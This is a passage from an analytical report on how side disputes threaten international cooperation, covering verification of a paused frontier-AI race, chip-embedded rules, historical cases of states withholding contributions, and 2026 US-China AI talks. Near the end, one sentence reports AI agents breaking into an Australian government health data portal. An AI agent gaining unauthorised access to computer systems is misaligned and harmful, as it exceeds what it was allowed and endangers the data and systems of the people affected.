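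States also have a legitimate reason to limit access, because inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance may also learn military or commercial secrets. That worry is likely to grow as relations worsen. Taps and sensors could reduce it if they let both sides confirm a claim without revealing the underlying model or data. Rivals may be able to develop such tools together before they agree on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) judges verification to be one of the more suitable areas for joint research, and cites the nuclear verification methods that the United States and the Soviet Union worked on together during the Cold War. It also warns that cooperation can expose sensitive information and give a partner a chance to plant hidden weaknesses in shared systems.

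### How long a verified pause can last

Even a pause that both sides respect may become harder to protect over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this problem with proposals such as Plan A in mind. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. In 2035 they pause frontier development at the level of top human experts, and they resume it in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres throughout the pause.

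The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower does its own research and also learns from the leader, and this learning initially accounts for 81% of its progress. It learns less from the leader as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch up if only the leader paused.

If the leader and the follower both pause, the gap between them stays the same. But they keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the model, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started cheating a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The leader has that long to discover the programme and respond.

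Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 from a pause that both respect, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered and 1 from an open race. If the leader discovers a secret programme in time, it resumes development and both countries end up in the race. A country that cheats can therefore expect

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p

where p is the chance of timely discovery. This is no better than 2.5 once p reaches about 32%, so monitoring can deter cheating without being close to perfect.

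The cost of monitoring sets the time limit on the pause. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance reaches 32%, the level needed to deter cheating, when mw is about 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and each gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The leader therefore needs at least 0.383 × 27/1.5, or about 6.9 months, to have a 32% chance of discovering the programme. The follower's catch-up time falls below this in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to either country.

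| Version of the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 18.9 |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
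| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

In the original model, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the agreement required the follower to match the leader's pace and inspectors verified this, the simulated chance of a catastrophe after a 36-month pause would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the risk that the two governments consider when deciding whether to comply, lowering it from 10% to 6.8%. This raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, so the pause can last until month 25.5.

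This benefit depends on verifying safety research, and a member can easily do too little of it. Inspectors could check how much computing time each country spends on it, but not whether the work is any good. The extra months also disappear if checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27%.

The month figures rest on illustrative values, so they are not forecasts. Some of the other assumptions also favor the agreement. The model treats every discovery as true and public, which rules out the false alarms in the Bayes example. With a 32% chance of discovery, a government that cheats anyway would escape discovery 68% of the time. When Gan uses the much higher risks of racing from the simulations, the pause holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, so its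 threat to restart is not believable. However, the model leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier.

The model has no side disputes, but its formulas suggest how one could affect a pause. Suppose Arden is the leader and demands a steel concession that takes 0.1 from Brevia for as long as the pause lasts. The pause is then worth only 2.4 to Brevia, so Brevia is more tempted to cheat and will pay for less monitoring. Arden would need about 8.7 months to discover a secret programme, and the pause could no longer hold after about month 12. If Arden instead gave Brevia a concession worth 0.1, the pause could last until about month 22. The two concessions are the same size, but satisfying Brevia matters more because it has the stronger temptation to cheat as the pause goes on.

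### Rules built into the chips

States could also make AI chips block forbidden work instead of only reporting it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare these options in *Part III* of a series on secure AI hardware. Both would use a tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip. In a verification-only agreement, the processor would let a state prove how it had used the chip, and the other members would decide how to respond to any violation. In an agreement with built-in rules, which no state could change on its own, the chip might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks.

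Verification-only agreements could be less stable than agreements whose rules are built into the chips, because every member would still control large numbers of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, the members could all immediately turn to the forbidden methods, starting a sudden and dangerous race. With built-in rules, a state would first have to make new chips without the restrictions or break the protection on its existing ones. Either would usually take time, and a quarrel over something like steel might cool in the meantime. Built-in rules would also be safer if a very short violation could give one state a decisive advantage. But Aarne and Petrie note that, with nearly continuous checks, the violator might have to gain that advantage within hours, which they do not find particularly plausible at present.

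Overall, they think that verification-only agreements would probably be more stable. In their model, a state has no reason to start a race if

W × (1 − c) × q < 1

where W is the value of winning compared with continued cooperation, c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the state's chance of winning if it breaks the agreement first. If W is 1.5 and c is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as q is below about 74%. Under verification alone, the other side can respond as soon as it detects a violation, which keeps q close to 50%. With built-in rules, a state that secretly found a way around them could gain a long lead while its rivals' chips still obeyed. The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If W is 2, the limit on q falls to about 56%.

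This comparison concerns states that might break an agreement in order to win the AI race. A state that wants a lower steel tariff may not be trying to win that race. Built-in rules would at least prevent it from suddenly withdrawing its restraint, but they would not ensure that it provided money, staff or incident reports.

They could also give members something new to withhold, which is their signature. In one design, all the major members have to sign each update to the rules, and chips lock if an update expires, for example after three months, without a replacement. Brevia could refuse to sign until Arden lifted the steel tariff. Aarne and Petrie recognise that a member could use this power to extract excessive concessions. The danger would be greatest if Brevia had secretly disabled the restrictions on its own chips, because the lock would then hurt only the others. To prevent this,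 members could let a majority extend the existing rules. But with only three members, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

### Refusing the inspectors

Members can withhold inspection access like any other contribution, as Russia did when it suspended American nuclear inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusing to cooperate as a violation. The other members could also presume that a state that refuses is hiding something more serious, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

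A side dispute weakens that presumption. Suppose a cheating state would refuse an inspection 90% of the time, while a compliant one would refuse only 2% of the time when relations are calm. If Arden initially puts the chance that Brevia is cheating at 5%, a refusal raises that estimate to 70%. During the steel dispute, a compliant Brevia might refuse 30% of the time to put pressure on Arden. Even if Arden then starts at 20%, a refusal raises the estimate only to 43%. A state that wants to cheat therefore benefits from a side dispute, which gives it an innocent explanation for keeping inspectors out.

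Suspending inspections also reduces the time Arden has to detect cheating. If Brevia starts a secret programme on the day it suspends inspections and readmits the inspectors two months later, Arden loses two months. In Gan's example, this would have the same effect as a leader that needs two months to restart, so the pause could hold only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. To avoid this, Arden would have to respond to the refusal without waiting for proof of cheating, but it would then risk ending the pause over a dispute about steel.

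Better monitoring helps even less when a member openly withholds cooperation. If Brevia announces that it will admit no inspectors until the tariff ends, Arden already knows what Brevia is doing and why. Sensors still running may reassure Arden that Brevia isn't also training a forbidden model, but they cannot make Brevia let the inspectors back in.

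## Past coalitions that lost contributions to side disputes

Governments have held back contributions to war efforts, disease control, nuclear disarmament and climate policy during unrelated quarrels. In the following four cases, governments stopped supplying something their partners expected, whereas Iceland only threatened to leave NATO during the Cod Wars. It is often hard to tell whether the quarrel was the real reason a government held back.

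### Prussia's price for fighting France, 1792–1795

Austria and Prussia became allies in February 1792 and were at war with revolutionary France within months. Britain, the Dutch Republic, Spain and several smaller states had joined them by 1793, forming the First Coalition. The members had different war aims, but all wanted to contain France. A French defeat would have protected every monarchy in Europe, including those that sent no troops, so each member had some reason to leave the fighting to the others.

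Prussia also wanted land in Poland, which had no part in the war. After the French turned back the allied invasion at Valmy in September 1792, King Frederick William II told Austria that he would fight another campaign only if he received Polish territory. In January 1793 Prussia and Russia agreed to take large parts of Poland, and Prussia promised to stay in the war. Prussia gained the port of Danzig and about a million new subjects.

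This concession to one ally angered another, Austria, which got no Polish land and learned the terms only after the deal was done. Prussia and Russia offered to support an old Austrian plan to exchange the Austrian Netherlands, roughly today's Belgium, for Bavaria. But Britain opposed the exchange because it wanted Austria to stay in the Netherlands as a barrier against France.

Prussian troops kept fighting in 1793 and helped recapture Mainz that July. In the autumn the king left the Rhine for Poland, where the parliament had resisted giving up the territory, and his generals did little to help the Austrians in Alsace. Early in 1794 Prussia announced it would bring most of its army home unless its allies paid for it. In the Treaty of The Hague, signed that April, Prussia promised 62,400 men in return for £50,000 a month from Britain and the Dutch Republic, plus £300,000 to get the army ready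 and an allowance for food.

The treaty let the powers paying for the army decide where it would fight. Britain wanted it in the Low Countries, where the French were advancing, but the Prussian commander, Möllendorf, kept it on the Rhine. The Poles had also risen against the occupying powers, and the Prussian king spent the summer besieging Warsaw with other troops. Prussia had its own grievance, because British money arrived late. Britain stopped paying in October 1794, after spending about £1.2 million. On 5 April 1795, Prussia made a separate peace with France at Basel and stayed out of the war for eleven years.

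The allies could see that the Prussian army was not moving, but they could not prove why. Möllendorf had a military argument for staying on the Rhine, since moving north would have left part of Germany exposed. When a member can give a technical reason for doing less, its partners have difficulty proving that it is holding back on purpose, as when a state blames delayed visas on a staff shortage.

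The two inducements to Prussia also worked differently. Nobody could take the Polish land back once Prussia occupied it, so the land gave Prussia no reason to keep fighting. Britain could stop its monthly subsidy and eventually did, but by then the money was one of the few things keeping Prussia in the war.

Prussia might have left the coalition even without Poland. It had spent Frederick the Great's large reserves, and several of the king's advisers had never liked fighting beside Austria, an old rival. The French also drove the Austrians out of the Austrian Netherlands in 1794 and overran the Dutch Republic in January 1795. Lack of money and defeat could explain why Prussia made peace, but not why it sent an army to Warsaw when it was short of men and money. Poland probably explains much of Prussia's inactivity in 1794, while its final exit had several causes.

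Spain made peace in July 1795, and Austria fought on until 1797. The coalition had lost the Low Countries before Prussia made peace at Basel, so the Prussian army's inactivity in 1794 may have done more harm than Prussia's formal withdrawal. Even that is uncertain, because by then France had raised far larger armies than its enemies expected.

### Indonesia's influenza samples

Since 1952, laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO) have tracked how influenza viruses change. Countries send samples without charge, and the laboratories use them to assess new strains and choose which ones companies use to make vaccines. Every country benefits from the warning about new strains, whether or not it sends samples.

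In early 2007 Indonesia announced that it would stop sending out samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. By then Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. She objected that companies in rich countries used the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Indonesia wanted guaranteed access to vaccines and a say in how others used its viruses.

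Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples was public from the start, and no other country could supply the strains circulating there. However, laboratories elsewhere already had earlier samples that Indonesia could not take back, including a 2005 strain that manufacturers used for vaccines. The tactic also put Indonesia's own citizens at risk, because they were the most exposed to the virus.

This case fits the definition of withholding less neatly than Prussia's does. Indonesia asked for a share of what companies made from its own contribution, which is close to bargaining over shares, rather than for a concession on a separate matter such as fishing limits or tariffs. Its demand linked two things that had been separate, the handling of samples by WHO's network and the distribution of vaccines by the market.

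Supari also had motives beyond vaccines. In 2008 she published a book suggesting that the United States could use the samples to develop biological weapons, which American officials denied. An agreement on vaccine supply could not have resolved that suspicion. Still, the demand for vaccines looks sincere, because it is hard to see what Indonesia would have gained from leaving the network.

WHO's members negotiated for four years. During the talks a different virus, H1N1, caused the 2009 pandemic, and rich countries reserved most of the early vaccine for themselves, which strengthened Indonesia's argument. In May 2011 the members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, in which countries agreed to promptly share influenza viruses with pandemic potential. Vaccine manufacturers that receive these viruses must sign contracts to provide benefits in return, choosing from options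 such as donating at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine production or reserving it at affordable prices. The industry also pays half the cost of running the network, and its share was about $28 million a year at the start.

Indonesia obtained much of what it wanted, and the shared effort gained money and firmer rules. But for several years the network had a gap in the country where H5N1 was killing the most people. The virus did not begin to spread easily between humans in that period, so nobody found out how much harm the gap could have done. If it had, historians would probably describe Indonesia's tactic as a disaster.

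### The same exchange in the Pandemic Agreement

The 2011 framework covers only influenza. After COVID-19, WHO's members tried to extend the exchange to other pathogens, and they adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Participating manufacturers are to make about 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The members could not agree on the details of the exchange, so they left them to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing.

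That decision has held up everything else. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, which carries a 2026 WHO statement, explains that countries need the annex before they can sign and ratify the agreement. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to be able to obtain genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries would then have to share sequences without a guarantee of receiving the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them. Companies can often work from a sequence without a physical sample, so a rule that covers only samples would leave a large gap.

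*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the September round for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. The members did not reach consensus, although delegates on both sides called the atmosphere calm. The draft still contained an open note about excluding influenza viruses. A few delegations thought the stakes were too high to rush. Fearon's argument about hard bargaining over long-lasting terms predicts this patience.

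A ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* mentions "significant progress" and three more sessions planned for January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target.

In these talks, developing countries are refusing to make promises until they know what they will get, as Brevia would refuse a treaty on inspections alone. They are not withholding anything they have already promised. A drawback of the link is that the parts of the agreement that do not depend on sharing pathogens must also wait for the annex. But without the link there might have been no agreement, since a poor country has little reason to accept a duty to share samples if others keep the vaccines.

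### Russia and the plutonium agreement

In 2000 Russia and the United States each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus weapons-grade plutonium. The combined amount was enough for about 17,000 nuclear weapons (Reif, 2016, *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement*). A 2010 amendment called for disposal to start in 2018, monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both countries, and everyone else, would benefit if the material became harder to turn back into weapons.

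On 3 October 2016, Vladimir Putin suspended the agreement. A draft law that he sent to parliament the same day set conditions for resuming it, which appear in TASS's *Russia may restart plutonium deal if US cancels Magnitsky Act*, from Russia's state news agency. The United States would have to:

- cut its forces and military infrastructure in countries that had joined NATO after 1 September 2000, back to their earlier level;
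- repeal the Magnitsky Act, a 2012 law against Russian officials accused of human rights abuses, along with parts of a 2014 law supporting Ukraine;
- lift all its sanctions on Russia and pay for the damage they had done, including Russia's losses from its own counter-sanctions;
- present a clear plan for disposing of its plutonium irreversibly.

Only the last item concerned plutonium. On paper this is an unusually clear example of linkage, because the demands appear in the same law as the contribution Russia was withholding. The timing also suggests that the wider quarrel played a part. Reif notes that the announcement came hours before Washington suspended talks with Moscow on ending the war in Syria. In the same month Russia suspended two smaller nuclear agreements, one on joint research and one on converting research reactors, and its Foreign Ministry described this as retaliation for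 sanctions over Ukraine.

Yet Russia also had a complaint about the agreement itself. The United States had promised to turn its plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides for nuclear power plants. Costs and delays at the fuel plant in South Carolina grew so large that the Obama administration decided to dilute the plutonium and bury it instead. Russia objected that burial would leave the plutonium at weapons grade, so someone could later dig it up and reuse it. The U.S. Energy Department replied that recovering it would be prohibitively difficult and expensive.

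The agreement required both sides' consent to a change of method. Reif reports that formal talks had not begun because Russia was waiting to see whether Congress would force the administration to keep the fuel plant. In *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an expert group, attributes the suspension largely to the unilateral change of method. Tabirian suggested in *U.S.-Russian Plutonium Disposition Deal Collapses Under Weight of MOX Battle* (2016) that the deal might be the most prominent casualty of an American domestic fight over the plant.

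If Russia had mainly wanted the United States to return to the agreed method, it could have asked for that alone. It also demanded troop cuts and compensation, which made a settlement almost impossible. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation* calls the list of demands "wide-ranging and unlikely". A government that expects a concession usually asks for something the other side might give. The list makes more sense as a public statement of grievances, or as a way for Russia to leave without appearing to be at fault.

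Russia gave up very little by suspending the agreement. The decree, translated in IPFM's *Decree by the President of the Russian Federation on the suspension* (2016), kept the plutonium out of weapons and all other military uses. Both countries already had far more weapons-grade plutonium than they could use, so neither was likely to turn this material into bombs. Other countries mainly lost the prospect of international monitoring, so the suspension gave Russia hardly any leverage. An official at the U.S. National Nuclear Security Administration told Reif's magazine that the suspension only strengthened the administration's intention to dilute and bury the plutonium.

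The United States met none of the conditions on NATO or sanctions, and it cancelled the fuel plant in 2018. Russia's State Duma approved a formal withdrawal on 8 October 2025 and the Federation Council followed on 22 October, according to IPFM's *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025). Putin signed it on 27 October. IPFM adds that the agreement had never legally entered into force because Russia never officially published its 2011 ratification law, although the 2016 bill referred to the date of the agreement's entry into force. Russia's promise not to use the plutonium for military purposes appears to stand, since the new law did not revoke the 2016 decree.

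### Russia and New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. The treaty protected both countries from an expensive arms race and lowered the risk of a nuclear war that would have harmed the whole world.

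The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* explains, and could not agree on how to resume them. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred US inspectors from its sites, arguing that Western sanctions had made it hard for its own inspectors to get visas and travel to the United States. On 21 February 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty.

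The Russian Foreign Ministry's statement that day began with Ukraine and what it described as an American attempt to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia. Ukraine had attacked some of the bases that the Americans wanted to inspect, and the ministry alleged that Washington had helped. It therefore called the request for inspections "utterly cynical". The ministry also had complaints about the treaty itself, accusing the United States of removing more than 100 launchers and bombers from the count by renaming them or by converting them in ways that Russia could not check. It also mentioned missile defence and the British and French nuclear forces.

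The ministry connected the war to the treaty through New START's preamble, which refers to indivisible security and to relations based on trust and cooperation. It argued that American hostility had destroyed the basis on which Russia signed. The 2016 bill on plutonium had similarly cited a radical change of circumstances. Governments can easily agree to warm language about their whole relationship when they sign a treaty, but a member can later use that language to justify not complying over almost any quarrel.

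Russia's conditions for returning were vaguer than in 2016. The ministry asked for political will and "general de-escalation". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov ruled out ending the suspension until the United States was ready to abandon its hostile policy, above all on Ukraine. *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), interpreted this as an attempt to win concessions on Ukraine by threatening an arms race. It also explained that the threat was weak because an arms race would cost both countries money, but Russia, with its much smaller economy and a war to pay for, would suffer more.

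Russia again kept the parts of the commitment that it could not abandon without some harm to its own interests. It promised to respect the numerical limits and to keep notifying the United States of missile launches, but it withheld access and data. The suspension was public, but it made Russia's compliance with the limits harder to verify. In 2023 the United States responded by halting most of its own data and notifications and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. It made no concession on Ukraine in return for inspections.

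The war in Ukraine better explains why Russia acted when it did than its complaints about the treaty do, though those complaints may have been sincere. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* describes a disagreement over how the United States had converted its B-52 bombers and other systems. That disagreement began years before the invasion, and Russia still agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty for five years.

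New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) describes the 2021 extension as a one-time option, so the treaty would have ended then even without the suspension. The suspension prevented three years of inspections and may have removed the chance to negotiate a replacement in time. Russia had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. TASS reported that Russia received no formal answer and considered both sides free of their obligations.

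Six months later there was still no dialogue on arms control, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát* quotes the Kremlin's spokesman in October 2026 calling for urgent talks and insisting that they cover British and French weapons. In November, Presidents Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That is a much weaker commitment than a treaty with limits and inspections.

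### China's talks with the United States

China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and objects to official American contact with it. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. On 5 August, two days after she left, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on illegal migration, criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change.

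Climate is the clearest public good on that list. China and the United States are the two largest emitters of greenhouse gases, and at the Glasgow climate conference in 2021 they agreed to set up a working group to speed up their efforts. John Kerry, the American climate envoy, complained that China's suspension of the talks punished the whole world, and developing countries most of all. Kerry had good reason to object to the choice of target, but the talks were only part of China's contribution. China kept its emissions targets and continued building solar and wind farms, which served its own economy.

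President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks when they met in Bali on 14 November 2022, 101 days after the suspension. The United States had made no concessions on Taiwan, and in September it had approved a further $1.1 billion in arms sales to the island. The working group began work after a joint climate statement in November 2023, and the two countries restored high-level military contacts that month.

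China did not name a concession that would have ended the suspension, and it could hardly have asked the United States to undo a visit that had already happened. It seems to have suspended climate cooperation more to punish the visit and discourage another than to get something in exchange. The suspension was also easy to reverse, because meetings can restart within weeks, whereas a member that abandoned its emissions policy would have to rebuild it.

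After the second suspension, talks did not resume before Biden left office in January 2025. American and Chinese officials had met in Washington in November 2023 for their first formal talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years. On 17 July 2024, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that it had halted discussion of another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The U.S. State Department responded that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while other problems in the relationship remained.

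China had wanted climate talks of its own accord, but it had long been reluctant to discuss limits on its nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia together had most of the world's warheads, while China's arsenal was much smaller and growing quickly. In the spring of 2024, American officials complained that China had not responded to proposals from the first round. China still resisted joining nuclear talks in November 2026. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) attributes this to the size of its arsenal, a reason unrelated to Taiwan. The arms sales may have determined when China suspended the talks, but China probably expected to lose little by doing so.

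### When the dispute is a pretext

A member that wants to leave a common effort has a reason to blame someone else. Its partners may treat it as unreliable in other matters if it simply stops contributing, but it can present itself as the injured party if it can cite a tariff or a war. Conversely, a government whose real grievance is the side dispute may look for faults in the agreement, because international law gives it more freedom to respond to a breach by the other side.

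The most direct way to tell whether a demand is more than an excuse is to see whether the member resumes its contribution once the demand is met. Prussia fought for another year after getting its land in 1793, so its demand was then more than an excuse. It did little in return for the 1794 subsidy. Among the other cases, the only full concession was the rule change for influenza viruses, which took four years. A partner rarely wants to run this test because it has to make the concession before it learns the answer. It could offer a small concession that it can withdraw, as Britain did with its monthly payments.

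A partner can also check whether the member valued the effort before the quarrel and whether anyone could meet its demand. China's behaviour on climate and arms control can be compared because the government and the side dispute were the same in both cases. China returned quickly to the climate talks, which it had wanted, but stayed away from the arms control talks, which it had not. Russia's 2016 list of demands suggests a pretext, because hardly anyone could have expected the United States to accept it. However, an extreme list can also be an opening bid, and Russia did have a real complaint about the disposal method.

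Both explanations may be partly right. Suppose that a commitment is worth 3 a year to Brevia in calm times and costs it 2, and that the side dispute lowers its value to 1.5 by making Brevia's voters hostile to Arden. Brevia then leaves. It would have stayed without the quarrel, or if the commitment had been worth 4 to begin with, so both the quarrel and the weak commitment were necessary. Prussia in 1795, Russia in 2016 and China in 2024 may all have been in a similar position, in which case there is no point in arguing over which cause was the real one. A partner could bring Brevia back by settling the quarrel, but that would not bring back a member that had wanted to leave all along.

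### What four failures cannot show

All four cases were included because a member withheld a contribution, so they cannot show how often side disputes harm common efforts. Four losses would be a rate of 40% if only 10 joint efforts had ever faced a serious side dispute, but 2% if 200 had. The number of disputes that left a common effort unharmed is unknown, and such disputes attract less attention.

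Even a reliable rate would have to be compared with the rate in efforts that had no side dispute. Suppose that members held back contributions in 20% of efforts with a side dispute and 15% of efforts without one. Most of the losses in the first group would then probably have occurred anyway, through shortage of money, changes of government or lack of interest. Prussia's empty treasury shows that this is possible. A proper study would therefore have to include efforts without side disputes, just as Poast included failed alliance negotiations.

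Some errors in the selection have the opposite effect and make withholding look less profitable than it may be. If Arden lifts the steel tariff as soon as Brevia hints at trouble with the visas, Brevia never has to withhold anything and no historian records a loss. The list may therefore omit the most successful threats. It also omits members that quietly sent their weaker scientists or reported an incident late. The remaining cases are mostly conspicuous ones in which withholding often failed.

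These cases are also weak evidence about linkage in general, because a list of contributions lost to linkage leaves out those that members made only because of it. Prussia kept its army in the field in 1793 in return for Polish land, and a promise of vaccines gave countries a reason to share influenza viruses after 2011.

The cases can show what governments choose to withhold. Prussia held back its main contribution, soldiers, who were expensive to supply. The more recent governments were more selective. Russia stopped inspections but promised to respect the warhead limits, and it suspended the plutonium agreement but kept the plutonium out of weapons. China stopped meetings but kept its climate policy. Talks, data and access are easy to interrupt and restore, and suspending them sends a clear message. In an AI safety agreement, the equivalents would be inspection visits and the exchange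 of incident reports. A member might well continue to respect a limit on training runs after it had stopped letting others verify this.

### The cases compared

| Case | Common effort | Side dispute | What the member withheld | Visible to partners? | What partners conceded | What happened to the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1792–95 | War against revolutionary France | Polish land, compensation for Austria, British subsidies | Troops | Yes, but the motive was open to argument | Polish land, then about £1.2 million | Prussia made a separate peace; Austria fought until 1797 |
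| Indonesia, from 2007 | Influenza monitoring | Access to vaccines, closely related to the effort | H5N1 samples | Yes, publicly announced | New rules on benefits in 2011 | Stronger after a gap of several years; wider pathogen annex unfinished in November 2026 |
| Russia, 2016 | Disposal of surplus plutonium | Sanctions, NATO forces, Ukraine | Participation in the agreement and its monitoring | Yes, by decree | Nothing on the side issues | Russia formally withdrew in 2025; pledge against military use appears to stand |
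| Russia, 2023 | Limits on long-range nuclear weapons | War in Ukraine | Inspections and data | Yes, though compliance became harder to see | Nothing on Ukraine | Treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement |
| China, 2022 | Climate cooperation | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Bilateral talks | Yes, publicly announced | Nothing on Taiwan | Leaders agreed to resume talks after 101 days |
| China, 2024 | Nuclear arms control | American arms sales to Taiwan | A second round of talks | Yes, publicly announced | Nothing on arms sales | No second round by January 2025; China still reluctant in November 2026 |

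## AI safety talks between states and disputes over chips, tariffs and territory

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on the risks of AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, even though President Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, computer chips and other goods the same day. The two governments have since moved the subject into their trade negotiations, where the same officials now handle AI risks and tariffs. Britain and the European Union, both American allies, have also faced trade demands involving their AI policies.

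### From Geneva to Washington

Biden and Xi had agreed to the Geneva talks when they met in California in November 2023. The United States said it had raised concerns at the talks about misuse of AI, including by China, while China said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. In Lima in November 2024, however, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing.

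The subject came up again in May 2026, when President Trump met Xi in Beijing. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries had agreed to new talks on AI safety but had announced few details. Officials in both countries had become more worried since April, when the American developer Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Chow also quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who argued that talks would help the United States understand China's progress and weaknesses. A government that values the talks for this reason would lose insight into the other country by suspending them, even if it doubted the danger from AI.

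The next AI talks took place in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. According to the Chinese Commerce Ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the consultations covered AI, tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reports that the AI dialogue was between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also lead the trade negotiations. The ministry called it the first dialogue on AI, presumably meaning the first within the trade talks.

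Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on risks and benefits | The two sides agreed on the establishment of an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits |
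| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |
| Limits on building or using AI | None in the AI passage | None in the AI passage |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text does not use the term. These differences are small, and both texts leave the same questions open. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

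The two governments had therefore only promised to build the channel at first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that the channel would depend on domestic rules in both countries requiring large AI developers to report serious incidents to their own government. The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other, and would probably need technical staff for the work. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. OpenAI's agents had already broken into a government health data portal in Australia.

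### What else the two governments wanted

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI was one of many subjects. The table lists the main disputes, combining the accounts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

| Issue | What the governments wanted | Position in late November 2026 |
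|---|---|---|
| AI chips | China wanted fewer American export controls | The United States had just tightened them |
| Rare earths, metals that many industries need | The United States wanted China to ease its export curbs | Shipments were far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025 |
| Farm goods | The United States wanted China to buy more | China was on track for its soybean pledge but had delivered only a fraction of its other promised purchases |
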